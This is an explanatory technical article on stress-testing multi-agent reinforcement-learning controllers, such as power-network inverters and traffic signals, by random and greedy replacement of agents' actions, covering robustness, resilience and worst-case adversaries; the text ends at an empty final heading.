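# Random and Greedy Action Perturbations as Stress Tests for Multi-Agent Controllers

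## Multi-agent controllers and where an action perturbation enters

A multi-agent controller is a team of decision-makers that run one machine or network together, each from its own measurements. Examples include drones in formation, traffic lights in a city and the two hands of a robot. Researchers train such teams by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error against a numerical reward, usually inside a simulator. The simulator carries out every command exactly as issued, but in real equipment motors jam, radio links drop, and an intruder may send false commands. An action perturbation tests how the team copes with such failures and interference. The tester lets each decision-maker choose its action as usual, changes some of the actions before they reach the environment, and measures the effect on the team's performance. The substitute action may be random or,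 in a greedy test, the one that looks worst for the team at that moment.

### Inverters on a power network

Voltage control in a local power network clearly shows the parts of a multi-agent control problem. Rooftop solar panels feed power back into lines built to deliver it. In strong sun, the current reverses and the voltage rises, while on evenings with heavy demand the voltage falls. Grid practice usually allows a deviation of 5%, so the voltage at every node has to stay between 0.95 and 1.05 "per unit" (a fraction of its nominal value). Each set of panels feeds the network through an inverter, which converts direct current to alternating current. An inverter can also shift the voltage by injecting or absorbing reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that flows back and forth without delivering energy.

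Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Active Voltage Control on Power Distribution Networks*, turned voltage control into a learning problem and published the simulator. Each inverter is an agent, one decision-maker in the team. The smallest network has 33 nodes and six agents spread over four regions; the larger ones have 22 and 38 agents. Every three minutes, each agent receives measurements from its own region (loads, solar output, voltages, and the inverters' reactive power at the previous step). It then picks a number that sets how much reactive power to inject or absorb, as a share of what the inverter could supply at that moment. For example, +0.5 means inject half of that amount, and −0.5 means absorb half. On the smallest network, the number must be between −0.8 and 0.8.

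All agents receive the same reward. It decreases with the deviation of voltages from nominal, averaged over the nodes, and to a lesser extent with the inverters' use of reactive power. The voltage at each node also depends on the power at every other node. This influence weakens with distance, so a bad action by one inverter disturbs its neighbours most.

The action is a share of the available reactive power, so the same wrong action does not always do the same damage. The amount available is √(s² − p²), where s is the inverter's capacity and p is the solar power passing through it. Wang and colleagues size each inverter 20% above the panels' peak output. At night p is zero, so the available reactive power is 1.2 times that peak. In full sun it falls to √(1.44 − 1), or about 0.66 times the peak. A wrong action of +0.8 therefore moves nearly twice as much reactive power at night as in full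 sun.

### The formal model

The standard model for such a team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, defines it by these ingredients:

- a set of agents, here the inverters;
- a set of states, each a full description of the network at one moment;
- a set of actions for each agent, where one choice from every agent makes up a joint action **a**;
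- a transition function, which gives the probability that joint action **a** in state s leads to state s′;
- a reward function R(s, **a**), which yields a single number for the whole team;
- a set of observations for each agent, with the probability of each observation;
- a horizon (the number of steps in an episode) or a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, or both.

A reward k steps ahead has weight γᵏ, where γ is the discount factor. Wang and colleagues use γ = 0.99, so a reward 69 steps ahead, about three and a half hours in their network, counts half as much as an immediate one. The whole team learns to maximise the team return, which is the discounted sum of the shared reward over an episode.

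A policy is the rule by which an agent turns what it has observed into an action, or into probabilities over actions. For agent i with observation history hᵢ, the policy πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ) is the probability of choosing aᵢ. The joint policy π is the product of these probabilities over all agents. This means that, given their histories, the agents choose separately, so one inverter's command does not depend on what the others choose at the same step. If one command is altered, the other agents can learn of it only from later observations.

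Finding the best joint policy exactly is infeasible for problems of realistic size. By Amato's counting formula, an agent with two actions and two possible observations has 128 deterministic policies over three steps, so two such agents have 16,384 joint policies. Over four steps, they have more than a billion. Practitioners therefore settle for policies learned from samples. These may do well in situations visited during training but have no guarantee of doing well in others, which is much of the reason for stress-testing them.

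The last piece of vocabulary is the Q-function. It gives the team return that follows if the agents take a given joint action now and follow their policies afterwards:

$$Q^{\pi}(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a})=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k\ge 0}\gamma^{k}r_{t+k}\;\Big|\;\mathbf{h}_t=\mathbf{h},\ \mathbf{a}_t=\mathbf{a},\ \text{then }\pi\Big]$$

Here **h** contains the histories of all agents. In practice, a neural network called the critic estimates this quantity. Because the critic takes the joint action as input, it can estimate the value of inverter 4 injecting at full power while the other five carry on. Someone looking for a harmful action can use these estimates to find one.

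### Training together, running apart

A rooftop inverter has only its regional measurements, so it can't run a critic that needs every agent's history and actions. The usual solution is to train the policies in simulation, where the critic can use any information, then discard the critic and install only the policies. The experiments repeatedly use three algorithms that work this way.

*Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu and colleagues, 2017) introduced MADDPG, which trains deterministic policies using a critic that takes in the observations and actions of all agents. Each policy uses only its own agent's observations. Noise added to the actions during training makes the agents explore.

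Amato describes MAPPO as the team version of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how much a policy can change in a single update. MAPPO policies usually give probabilities over actions, and the agents learn from one shared estimate of the return that doesn't take actions as input.

HAPPO also builds on PPO but updates the agents one after another, so that each update accounts for the earlier ones. Each agent has its own network, whereas MAPPO agents often share one.

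A trained MADDPG team gives the tester a function that ranks actions, but a MAPPO team does not, so greedy tests have to work around this difference. Wang and colleagues found that the algorithms also perform differently without perturbations. MADDPG generally did well on all their networks, while MAPPO, which is strong on games, did poorly. They suspected that MAPPO's cautious updates could not keep up with fast-changing conditions.

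### One control step

Suppose the voltage in the six-inverter network is near its upper limit at noon on a sunny day. Each agent receives its region's measurements, and its policy outputs an action. For inverter 4, that action is −0.6, which absorbs reactive power and lowers the voltage. The perturbation enters after the policy chooses the action and before the inverter receives it. With some fixed probability, the tester replaces −0.6 with another action, such as +0.6. The simulator then computes the new voltages from the six actions it receives, and the agents get one shared reward. Loads and sunlight change, and the next measurements arrive.

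The perturbation changes neither the policy nor its inputs at that step. At the next step, the region's voltage is higher than it would have been, and the measurements include the reactive power that inverter 4 actually delivered, so any policy that has learned to use them can find evidence of the stray command. Altering actions overrides a choice the agent made from true measurements, whereas altering observations gives the agent false measurements but leaves the choice to it.

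Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, who trained all three algorithms on robot hands, drones, traffic and this same voltage problem, write the perturbation as a mixture. With π′ for the rule that supplies substitutes:

$$\pi_{\varepsilon}=\varepsilon\,\pi'+(1-\varepsilon)\,\pi$$

The formula means that an agent executes the substitute action with probability ε and the policy's action otherwise. ε is the perturbation rate, and one replacement of one agent's action at one step is a hit. The plus sign adds probabilities rather than actions. For example, if the policy always chooses −0.6 for inverter 4, the substitute is always +0.6 and ε is 0.1, then the inverter executes −0.6 in about 90% of steps and +0.6 in the rest, never a value in between.

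### Replacing an action and blending it

There is a second way to disturb an action, and the formulas look so alike that they are easy to confuse. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, define both, for a single agent facing an adversary that picks the most damaging substitutes. In their first definition the adversary's action takes the place of the agent's with probability α, which is the mixture above under another letter. In the second, the environment receives a weighted average of the two actions at every step:

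$$a_{\text{executed}}=(1-\alpha)\,a+\alpha\,a'$$

With the same numbers as before, blending gives 0.9 × (−0.6) + 0.1 × 0.6 = −0.48 every time. Replacement has the same long-run average, but the inverter usually acts correctly and occasionally does the opposite of what it should, whereas under blending its response is always slightly too weak. A blend with α = 0.1 can shift an action by at most a tenth of the permitted range, or 0.16 here, while replacement can shift it by the full 1.6.

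Whether the steady shortfall or the occasional reversal does more harm depends on how close the voltage is to its limits. If the voltage is well inside the allowed band, the shortfall has almost no effect, but a reversal may push a node over the limit. If the voltage is already at the edge, the shortfall can keep it outside the band for hours.

Tessler and colleagues compare replacement to an abrupt interruption, such as somebody suddenly pushing a robot, and blending to a constant interfering force. For example, if a robot is heavier than its simulated model, the extra weight acts like a force against every movement. They offer this comparison as an intuition, and it is a reasonable one, though a real push has its own size and direction, which may not match any command the robot could have given.

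Blending also requires actions that can be averaged, such as reactive power. It does not work for a traffic signal that must pick one of a few phases, because a weighted average of two phases is not a phase. Replacement works for both kinds of action, and Li and colleagues use it in their action tests, whose environments include traffic signals with discrete choices.

### Robustness and resilience

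A perturbed episode can answer two questions: how well the team does while the trouble lasts, and how well it does once the trouble is over. Li and colleagues give each its own measure and complain, with examples, that earlier work on multi-agent learning used the two words interchangeably. Robustness is the team return while the perturbation is going on:

$$J^{\text{robust}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{u\sim\mathcal{U}}\,\mathbb{E}_{s_0\sim\rho_0}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi,u}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}r_t\;\Big|\;s_0\Big]$$

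Here u is one particular perturbation drawn from the set 𝒰 that the tester has decided to consider, and s₀ is an ordinary starting state drawn from ρ₀. Resilience is the team return after the perturbation has stopped, starting from the state that it left behind:

$$J^{\text{resilience}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{u\sim\mathcal{U}}\,\mathbb{E}_{s_u\sim\rho_u}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=t_u}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}r_t\;\Big|\;s_0=s_u\Big]$$

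The inner expectation no longer contains u, because every action from step t_u onwards is executed as chosen. The perturbation's only remaining effect is the state s_u. For the inverters, robustness covers the hours when commands are perturbed, and resilience covers the hours after the repair, when the voltages may still be far outside their allowed band.

Both scores measure the return under perturbation, not how far it falls from the unperturbed return. By this definition, a team whose return drops from −10 to −20 is more robust than one whose return drops from −25 to −26, even though the second team loses only 1. Both scores also average over the perturbations considered, whereas the older theory of robust control would use the worst one.

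In their experiments, Li and colleagues compute the resilience score over a new episode that starts from the perturbed state the trained team reached. A team that kept the voltages close to normal during the disturbance therefore starts its recovery from an easier state than one that let them drift far from normal. A high resilience score may reflect either skill at recovering or a starting state that needed little recovery.

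A team can still have one of these two properties without the other, and Li and colleagues describe cases of each kind. Some teams recover well from many kinds of unusual starting states but fail under persistent disturbance, because small errors keep disrupting their fine control. Others perform reliably under constant disturbance but cannot recover from an unusual state, often one that was rare in training.

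### The four tests

Two choices define an action test of this kind. One is the source of the substitute. Random replacement draws it at random from the allowed actions. Greedy replacement picks the action with the lowest Q-value or, where no Q-function exists, the action that the policy finds least likely. The other choice is the scope, meaning which agents the perturbation can reach. Li and colleagues set ε at 0.1 when it can reach every agent and at 0.2 when it can reach only one, which gives four combinations:

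| | All-agents test (ε = 0.1 for each agent) | One-agent test (ε = 0.2 for one agent) |
|---|---|---|
| Random replacement | Any agent may act at random, each in about one step in ten | One agent acts at random in about one step in five; the rest always act as chosen |
| Greedy replacement | Any agent may take its worst-looking action, each in about one step in ten | One agent takes its worst-looking action in about one step in five; the rest always act as chosen |

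The columns differ in budget as well as scope. A test's budget is the expected number of perturbed actions per step across the team. For six inverters, it is 0.6 in the left column and 0.2 in the right. The one-agent test perturbs its target more often, but it perturbs fewer actions across the team.

Li and colleagues add a learned adversary as a third source of substitutes. It is a policy trained to minimise the team return over the whole episode. In their general description, the adversary has the same two rates as the other sources, but in their appendix the one-agent version acts with probability 1, so a single agent works against its team at every step.

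## Random replacement: how the test works and what it measures

Random replacement is the easiest of these tests to run because the tester needs only a way to intercept commands, not a Q-function or access to the policies' probabilities.

### The procedure

The tester first fixes the perturbation rate ε, the scope and the number of episodes. Each control step then runs as follows:

1. Every agent receives its observation, and its policy chooses an action.
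2. For each agent in scope, the tester draws a number uniformly between 0 and 1. If the number is below ε, the tester replaces that agent's action.
3. If actions are discrete, the tester lists the actions that are valid at that moment and picks one, each with the same probability. If actions are continuous, the tester draws each component uniformly between its lower and upper limits.
4. The simulator carries out the resulting joint action and returns the reward and the next observations.

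The robustness score is the team return averaged over the episodes. The draws are independent across agents and steps, so a replacement at one step doesn't change the chance of one at the next.

With discrete actions, the random action is sometimes the same as the one it replaces. For a traffic signal with four phases, this happens in a quarter of replacements, so at ε = 0.1 the signal departs from its policy in 7.5% of steps instead of 10%.

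With continuous actions, the size of the disturbance depends on the action the policy chose. On the inverters' range of −0.8 to 0.8, a uniform random action differs from the policy's by 0.4 on average if the policy chose 0, but by 0.625 if it chose −0.6. The same replacement rate therefore disturbs the network more when the inverters are working near their limits.

### Gaussian noise on the action

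"Action noise" often refers to a different disturbance, in which the tester adds a random number from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) to every action and clips the result to the allowed range. MADDPG's exploration noise, for example, is additive. Like blending, Gaussian noise shifts every action a little instead of replacing a few completely.

Random replacement and Gaussian noise still differ when they are equally strong on average. Suppose an inverter's policy again chooses −0.6. Random replacement at ε = 0.1 has the same mean squared deviation from that command as Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.24. Yet replacement makes the inverter inject power instead of absorbing it in 5% of steps, compared with about 0.6% under Gaussian noise. A controller that tolerates small errors but not reversals would therefore pass the Gaussian test but fail the replacement test.

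A test can also add noise to the probabilities from which an agent draws its action. *The Price of Paranoia* (2026) describes such a test in a game where two players can hunt a stag together or a hare alone. With noise of standard deviation 1.0 on the partner's probabilities, a risk-seeking learner still chose the stag more than 92% of the time, and ordinary PPO about 75%. Halving the noise made little difference, perhaps because probabilities only range from 0 to 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 already overwhelms the partner's strategy.

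A disturbance can also be systematic. Kim, Byeon and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested simulated walking robots by multiplying every action by a constant for the whole episode and adding a "wind" that built up with forward speed. A policy with memory can detect a constant multiplier from its effects and compensate for it. Random replacement has no such pattern to detect, because past replacements don't help predict the next one.

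### The same policy in a different environment

At a fixed rate, random replacement is mathematically the same as running the unperturbed policy in an environment with altered dynamics. To see why, imagine moving the tester's random draws inside the simulator. The policies still choose joint action **a**, and the altered simulator converts it into an executed joint action **b** with probability

$$\mu_{\varepsilon}(\mathbf{b}\mid s,\mathbf{a})=\prod_i\Big[(1-\varepsilon_i)\,\mathbf{1}\{b_i=a_i\}+\varepsilon_i\,U_i(b_i\mid s)\Big]$$

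Here εᵢ is the rate for agent i (zero if the agent is out of scope), the indicator **1** equals 1 when the executed action is the chosen one and 0 otherwise, and Uᵢ is the uniform distribution over the agent's valid actions. Averaging over **b** gives the new transition and reward functions:

$$P_{\varepsilon}(s'\mid s,\mathbf{a})=\sum_{\mathbf{b}}\mu_{\varepsilon}(\mathbf{b}\mid s,\mathbf{a})\,P(s'\mid s,\mathbf{b}),\qquad R_{\varepsilon}(s,\mathbf{a})=\sum_{\mathbf{b}}\mu_{\varepsilon}(\mathbf{b}\mid s,\mathbf{a})\,R(s,\mathbf{b})$$

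For continuous actions, the sums become integrals. Every sequence of states and chosen actions has the same probability in both descriptions, so the expected return is the same.

With six inverters and ε = 0.1 for each, the altered network carries out the chosen joint action exactly in 53% of steps. It replaces one inverter's command in 35% of steps and two or more in 11%.

The equivalence requires the draws to depend only on the current state and the chosen actions. If a hit made further hits more likely, as with a motor that stays jammed, the altered environment's state would also have to include which agents were failing.

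Two controllers compared under random replacement at the same rate and scope face the same altered environment, even if their policies and critics differ. A greedy test uses the controller's own critic or action probabilities to choose substitutes, so each controller faces a different environment.

The equivalence also makes clear what the score measures. For a small rate that is the same for every agent in scope, the expected loss of return is approximately

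$$J(\pi)-J_{\varepsilon}(\pi)\approx\varepsilon\sum_i\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^{t}\big(Q^{\pi}(\mathbf{h}_t,\mathbf{a}_t)-\bar{Q}^{\pi}_i(\mathbf{h}_t,\mathbf{a}_t)\big)\Big]$$

where Q̄ᵢ is the Q-value averaged over all substitutes for agent i, with the other agents' actions unchanged. The term in the inner brackets is the average cost of one hit on agent i. If one of ten available actions costs 100 units of return and the other nine cost nothing, a hit counts as a loss of 10. Random replacement therefore measures average damage, over the available actions and over the situations that the team normally visits.

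### Rare disasters

An average over a limited number of episodes can easily leave out the worst outcomes. Suppose the random replacements combine to cause a disaster with probability 0.001 per episode. A tester who runs 100 episodes will see no disaster about 90% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905), and needs about 3,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If 100 episodes pass without a disaster, the tester can only conclude, with 95% confidence, that the disaster rate is below about 3%.

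Combinations of hits can easily be this rare. The voltage episodes that Li and colleagues use last roughly 200 steps. Suppose a network fails only when two particular inverters both receive substitutes above +0.6 at the same step. At ε = 0.1, this happens in about 3% of episodes, so the chance of seeing it at least once in 100 episodes is 96%. If the failure requires three particular inverters, it happens in about one episode in 2,560, and the chance of seeing it in 100 episodes falls to 4%.

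Trained teams can fail very rarely when their actions are not perturbed. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports tests of 25,000 episodes per environment, each started from a uniformly random initial state. An episode counted as a failure if its return was more than two standard deviations below the mean. Depending on the environment, policies trained with a decentralised method failed in 0.0% to 5.6% of episodes, and centrally trained policies failed in 0.0% to 4.7%. Policies failed least in Coin Collector, where the rate was at most 0.04%. At that rate, a test of 100 episodes has at least a 96% chance of finding no failures.

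Running more episodes reduces the sampling error, but the mean still doesn't distinguish rare, large losses from frequent, small ones. A controller that loses 1,000 units of return once in 1,000 episodes loses 1 unit per episode on average, the same as a controller that loses 1 unit in every episode through slightly clumsy control. An operator would probably regard the two very differently. Reporting the worst episodes or the failure rate next to the mean would show the difference.

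A tester could also raise ε so that disasters occur more often, then weight each episode by its probability at the original rate divided by its probability at the raised rate. The resulting estimate is correct on average, but each weight is a product of ratios, one for every random draw. Six inverters over 200 steps need 1,200 draws to decide which actions to replace. Raising ε from 0.1 to just 0.11 more than triples the mean squared weight, and at 0.3 a handful of episodes would dominate the estimate. The method is practical only for short stretches of an episode.

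Even frequent damage can also fail to show up in the return. In *The Informational Cost of Agency*, Hafez, Reid and Nazeri (2026) applied eight kinds of disturbance to each of 21 trained controllers of a simulated running robot. A monitor that used only the reward detected 44.0% of the disturbances, while one based on how well observations, actions and outcomes predicted one another detected 89.3%. The comparison somewhat favours the second monitor, because it raised an alarm if any of four signals crossed its threshold, while the reward monitor had only one signal. Still, the paper's explanation is plausible: a policy can partly compensate for a disturbance, so its reward barely changes while its control gets worse. These were single-agent controllers, but a team can compensate similarly when some agents make up for others' errors.

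### Why training with noise can leave a margin

The altered environment often has a different best policy from the original. A standard illustration is cliff walking, from Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning. R Documentation's *Cliff_walking {pomdp}* describes a grid of 4 rows and 12 columns, with the start in the bottom left corner and the goal in the bottom right. The ten squares between them are a cliff. Every move earns a reward of -1, except that stepping off the cliff earns -100 and sends the agent back to the start.

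The shortest route runs along the edge of the cliff and takes 13 moves. Without perturbations it is the best possible. Now let a uniformly random move replace the chosen one with probability 0.1. One random move in four goes down, so each step taken directly above the cliff carries a 2.5% risk of a fall. Over ten such squares, the risk is about 22%. A route one row higher takes 15 moves, but a fall from it requires two bad moves in quick succession: one down to the edge and another before the agent has climbed back. That risk is about 0.6% for the whole crossing. (Both routes also carry a 2.5% risk at the start square, where a random move to the right leads straight into the cliff.)

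The detour takes two extra moves and becomes the better route once the replacement rate exceeds roughly 0.8%. A policy that is best without perturbations can therefore be much worse than the alternative at even a modest replacement rate.

However, random moves during training do not guarantee that an agent learns the safer route. Two classic algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, can train on this grid with the same exploration rule, a random move 10% of the time. Q-learning updates its estimates as if the agent will take the best-looking action at the next step. It learns the route along the edge, and the agent keeps falling off during training. Sarsa updates its estimates using the action the agent actually takes next, including random ones. This lowers its estimates for squares near the cliff, so it learns a longer route through the upper part of the grid. If the exploration rate gradually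 falls to zero, both algorithms eventually learn the route along the edge.

The margin therefore comes from value estimates that account for the reward lost to future random moves. Training with noisy actions tends to produce such estimates when the algorithm learns from the returns that followed those actions and the noise continues until the end of training. The size of the margin also depends on the kind of noise. A policy trained with small Gaussian errors learns to allow for small errors, which may not be enough when a test replaces whole actions.

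### Win rate against replacement rate

Li and colleagues tested one rate for each scope, which gives a single point on the curve of return against rate. Kim and colleagues tested three rates, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, in SMAX, a fast version of a StarCraft combat benchmark in which a team of units fights scripted enemies. They compared MAPPO with their own method, LEICA, which builds on MAPPO by adding a reward for actions whose effects shape what the enemies do later. They used five combat tasks, with eight training seeds for each.

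The ally-action test is an all-agents test with random replacement. The "seen" columns below give win rates against ten enemy configurations used in training, and the "unseen" columns give win rates against five others. The first row comes from the paper's main comparison, in which no actions were replaced.

| Replacement rate for allies | LEICA, seen | MAPPO, seen | LEICA, unseen | MAPPO, unseen |
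|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.1% | 53.7% | 55.1% | 19.7% |
| 0.1 | 60.4% | 52.2% | 32.0% | 18.4% |
| 0.2 | 50.0% | 39.6% | 12.0% | 2.7% |
| 0.4 | 30.1% | 29.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

LEICA wins clearly more often at rates of 0.1 and 0.2. At 0.4, the difference against seen enemies is 0.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.7 to 2.1), so the two methods are indistinguishable there. Someone who tested only at 0.4 would have concluded that the choice of method made no difference.

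The number of actions replaced at once may explain why the advantage disappears. In the task with five allies, the team's chosen joint action is carried out unchanged in 59% of steps at a rate of 0.1, but in only 8% at a rate of 0.4. With ten allies, the figures are 35% and 0.6%. At the highest rate, the two policies rarely carry out a coordinated move, so differences in how well they coordinate have little effect. Against unseen enemies, neither team ever wins, so the test can no longer distinguish them.

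The effect of a random replacement in SMAX also changes during a battle. A unit can always move in four directions or stop, and it gains one attack action for each enemy in reach. With no enemy in reach, a random action moves the unit or leaves it standing. With six in reach, a random action has a 6 in 11 chance of being an attack, which may be close to what the policy would have done. The same replacement rate can therefore do more harm while the team is taking up its positions than in the middle of the fight.

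Kim and colleagues do not say whether they retrained the policies under replacement. If they did, the lower rows show how well each method learns with unreliable actions, rather than how well an already trained controller withstands them.

The opponent-action test replaces the enemies' actions and leaves the team's own actions alone. This changes the team's environment, so the test measures adaptation to different enemies rather than robustness to errors within the team. Random actions also weaken the enemies. Against seen configurations, LEICA's win rate rises from 71.3% at a replacement rate of 0.1 to 83.7% at 0.2 and 96.4% at 0.4, while MAPPO's rises from 27.8% to 64.0% and 95.6% at the same rates. At 0.4 the two methods are again indistinguishable, this time because both nearly always win.

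MAPPO's 27.8% win rate is puzzling because it is about half the 53.7% it achieves against the same enemies when they make no random moves. Kim and colleagues offer no explanation. If they did not retrain the policies, MAPPO may have fitted its tactics so closely to the scripts that a few random moves make familiar enemies effectively new to it. Its win rate against unseen enemies is almost the same at that replacement rate (24.1%), which fits this explanation.

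## Greedy replacement: how the worst-looking action is chosen and when it is not the worst

Random replacement measures the average damage from a wrong action, while greedy replacement is meant to do the most damage a single replacement can. Li and colleagues pick the action with the lowest Q-value or, for teams without a Q-function, the least likely action.

By that wording, the first rule would apply to MADDPG teams and the second to MAPPO and HAPPO teams. One rule can do much more harm than the other, so the greedy scores of a MADDPG team and a MAPPO team may not come from equally severe tests.

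### The lowest Q-value

For agent i, the first rule picks

$$a_i'\in\arg\min_{b}\;Q^{\pi}\big(\mathbf{h},(b,\mathbf{a}_{-i})\big)$$

where **a**₋ᵢ stands for the actions that the other agents have chosen. For a traffic signal with four phases, the tester evaluates the critic four times and takes the lowest value. An inverter has a continuous range, so the tester can try 17 settings from −0.8 to 0.8 in steps of 0.1. An agent with many joints has too many combinations for a grid. There the tester follows the critic's gradient downhill, which may end at an action that is only worse than its neighbours.

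If the critic is exact and the test can change only one agent's actions, greedy replacement cannot raise the expected return, because each substitute is at best as good as the policy's average choice. Random replacement may raise it if the policy is poor.

### The least likely action

*Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lee, Ghadai and colleagues, 2019) gives the reasoning behind the second rule. Training makes actions with high returns more probable, so probability can stand in for return when there is no Q-function. This makes it reasonable to expect likely actions to be good, but gives only weak support for expecting the least likely action to be the worst. In basic policy-gradient training, the average change in an action's probability is proportional to how often the policy tries that action, so once an action is rare, its probability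 barely changes, whether it is disastrous or second best.

Suppose a traffic signal faces a long queue on the main road and an empty side road:

| Phase | Probability | Q-value |
|---|---|---|
| Main road, both directions | 0.90 | −10 |
| Side road | 0.06 | −40 |
| Main road northbound, with left turns | 0.03 | −12 |
| Main road southbound, with left turns | 0.01 | −11 |

This ordering could arise if the last phase is always slightly worse than the first, so training almost eliminates it, while the side-road phase is correct in situations that produce similar sensor readings.

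The policy's average value here is −11.87. The least likely phase has a value of −11, so this supposedly worst-case replacement slightly improves traffic. A random replacement averages −18.25, and the lowest-Q phase gives −40. On these numbers, a team tested with the least likely action would look perfectly robust.

With continuous actions, MAPPO policies usually draw from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The logarithm of its density is

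$$\log\pi(a)=-\frac{(a-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}-\log\big(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}\big)$$

Under a Gaussian policy with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the probability density of an action falls as the action moves away from μ. The least likely action is therefore whichever end of the allowed range is farther from μ, whatever the value of σ. For an inverter with a range of −0.8 to 0.8 and a mean of −0.6, that action is +0.8, a jump of 1.4 from the mean. A random replacement gives an average jump of 0.625. Even when the mean is at the centre of the range, the greedy jump is 0.8.

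If an agent's action has several components with independent noise, the same argument applies to each. In a robot hand, every joint the agent controls would move to its farther limit at once.

An extreme command is not always harmful. Suppose the voltage is close to its upper limit, the neighbouring inverters are already absorbing plenty of reactive power, and inverter 4 has a mean of +0.1. The second rule then commands −0.8, which absorbs more reactive power and lowers the voltage. The dangerous command would be +0.8, which the rule would have picked if the mean had been −0.1. For bell-shaped policies, the rule is better described as a test of large, abrupt commands, some of which are the worst available.

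### The worst case over an episode

Even an exact Q-function ranks actions by the damage of a single hit, whereas a test delivers many. Tessler and colleagues define the worst case over the whole episode for a single agent. In the notation used here, the value of a policy is its return under the worst possible rule for substitutes:

$$v_{\varepsilon}^{\pi}(s)=\min_{\bar\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{(1-\varepsilon)\pi+\varepsilon\bar\pi}\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^{t}r_t\;\Big|\;s_0=s\Big]$$

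Uniform random draws and greedy replacement are both choices of the substitute rule π̄, so at the same replacement rate, a policy's score under either one is at least as high as its minimum score over all choices of π̄. A policy is optimal in the robust sense if it makes this minimum as large as possible.

This is a game between the agent and an adversary with opposite interests. Tessler and colleagues prove that, under replacement, some optimal policy is deterministic, whereas in many games of this kind, including rock-paper-scissors, a player must randomise to avoid being predictable. They also prove that the value is the same whichever side commits to its policy first.

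The equation for the optimal value makes the reason visible. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty*, derive it for episodes of fixed length:

$$V^{*}_{h}(s)=(1-\varepsilon)\max_{a}Q^{*}_{h}(s,a)+\varepsilon\min_{b}Q^{*}_{h}(s,b)$$

Here h is the step, and Q\* is the immediate reward plus the expected value of V\* at the next step, so it already includes the harm from later hits. At any step, only one side acts. Their choices sit in separate terms, and neither side's best action depends on what the other would have done. (Blending merges both actions into one command, and there the best policy may have to be random.)

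The adversary does not need to remember the past as long as the policy has no memory. For team policies, the 2026 paper *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* proves that an adversary that uses the full history can do no more harm than one that makes the most harmful choice at each step, provided that the choice accounts for later steps.

Tessler and colleagues compute the solution by policy iteration:

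1. Hold the adversary fixed and find the agent's best policy against it.
2. Calculate the value of each state when the two act together, hits included.
3. In each state, give the adversary the action that minimises the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state.
4. Repeat until nothing changes.

Each round multiplies the remaining error by at most γ. At γ = 0.99, the error is guaranteed to at least halve every 69 rounds, and it may shrink much faster.

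A tester who already has a finished policy needs only the adversary and can skip step 1. If the first adversary copies the policy, its hits change nothing, so step 2 gives the ordinary Q-values and step 3 picks the action with the lowest one. Greedy replacement is this procedure stopped after one round. It ranks actions as if the team will play undisturbed afterwards, although the test will keep replacing actions.

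### Two steps in which random beats greedy

A small example illustrates how much that assumption can matter. An agent starts in state S and acts twice, with a replacement rate of 0.2 and no discounting. The table gives the cost of each action and, for actions taken in S, the next state.

| State | Policy's own action | Action a | Action b |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0, stays in S | 1, stays in S | 0.5, moves to T |
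| T | 0 | 0 | 100 |

T could be a drone's position close to a wall. The drone loses little reward by getting there, and an undisturbed policy flies it away safely, but one more wrong command causes a crash.

At the first step, the ordinary Q-values are 0 for the policy's action, −1 for a and −0.5 for b, so greedy replacement picks a. The agent stays in S, where a is again the greedy choice, so the expected loss is 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.40. Neither the policy nor the greedy test takes the agent to T.

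The optimal adversary accounts for the second hit, which has an expected loss of 0.2 in S and 0.2 × 100 = 20 in T. Action a is therefore worth 1.2 to the adversary at the first step, and b is worth 20.5. The total expected loss is 0.2 × 20.5 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 4.26, more than ten times the loss under the greedy adversary.

Random replacement sometimes stumbles on the same route:

| Source of the substitute | Expected loss |
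|---|---|
| Greedy replacement | 0.40 |
| Random replacement, all three actions equally likely | 0.638 |
| Random replacement, only a and b, equally likely | 1.285 |
| Optimal adversary | 4.26 |

Both versions of the random test do more damage than the greedy test, so a controller's greedy score is not a lower bound on its return, even with a perfect critic. A second round of the policy iteration would have found the optimal adversary here, because the values in that round include the expected damage of 20 that an adversary can inflict in T.

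How serious the error is depends on the replacement rate. Below a rate of about 0.5%, a second hit is so unlikely that a is the adversary's best first move. The random test with all three actions overtakes the greedy one at a rate of about 9%. More generally, greedy replacement with an exact critic comes close to the worst case when hits are rare enough for the team to recover from one before the next. In an all-agents test on six inverters at ε = 0.1, at least one inverter is hit every 2.1 steps on average, and a 200-step episode contains about 120 hits, so it is not safe to assume that the team recovers between them.

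Lee and colleagues compared attacks with and without foresight on single agents. Their myopic attack adds a bounded disturbance to each action, chosen as if all later actions will be undisturbed. Their look-ahead attack simulates several steps into the future and spreads one shared budget over them, replanning at every step. With the same total budget, the look-ahead attack reduced performance significantly more. This advantage may come mostly from timing, because the look-ahead attack sets the direction of each disturbance with the same short-sighted measure of harm and uses the simulation mainly to decide how much of the budget to spend at each step. A test with a fixed replacement rate does not allow this kind of timing.

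### Substitutes that cancel out

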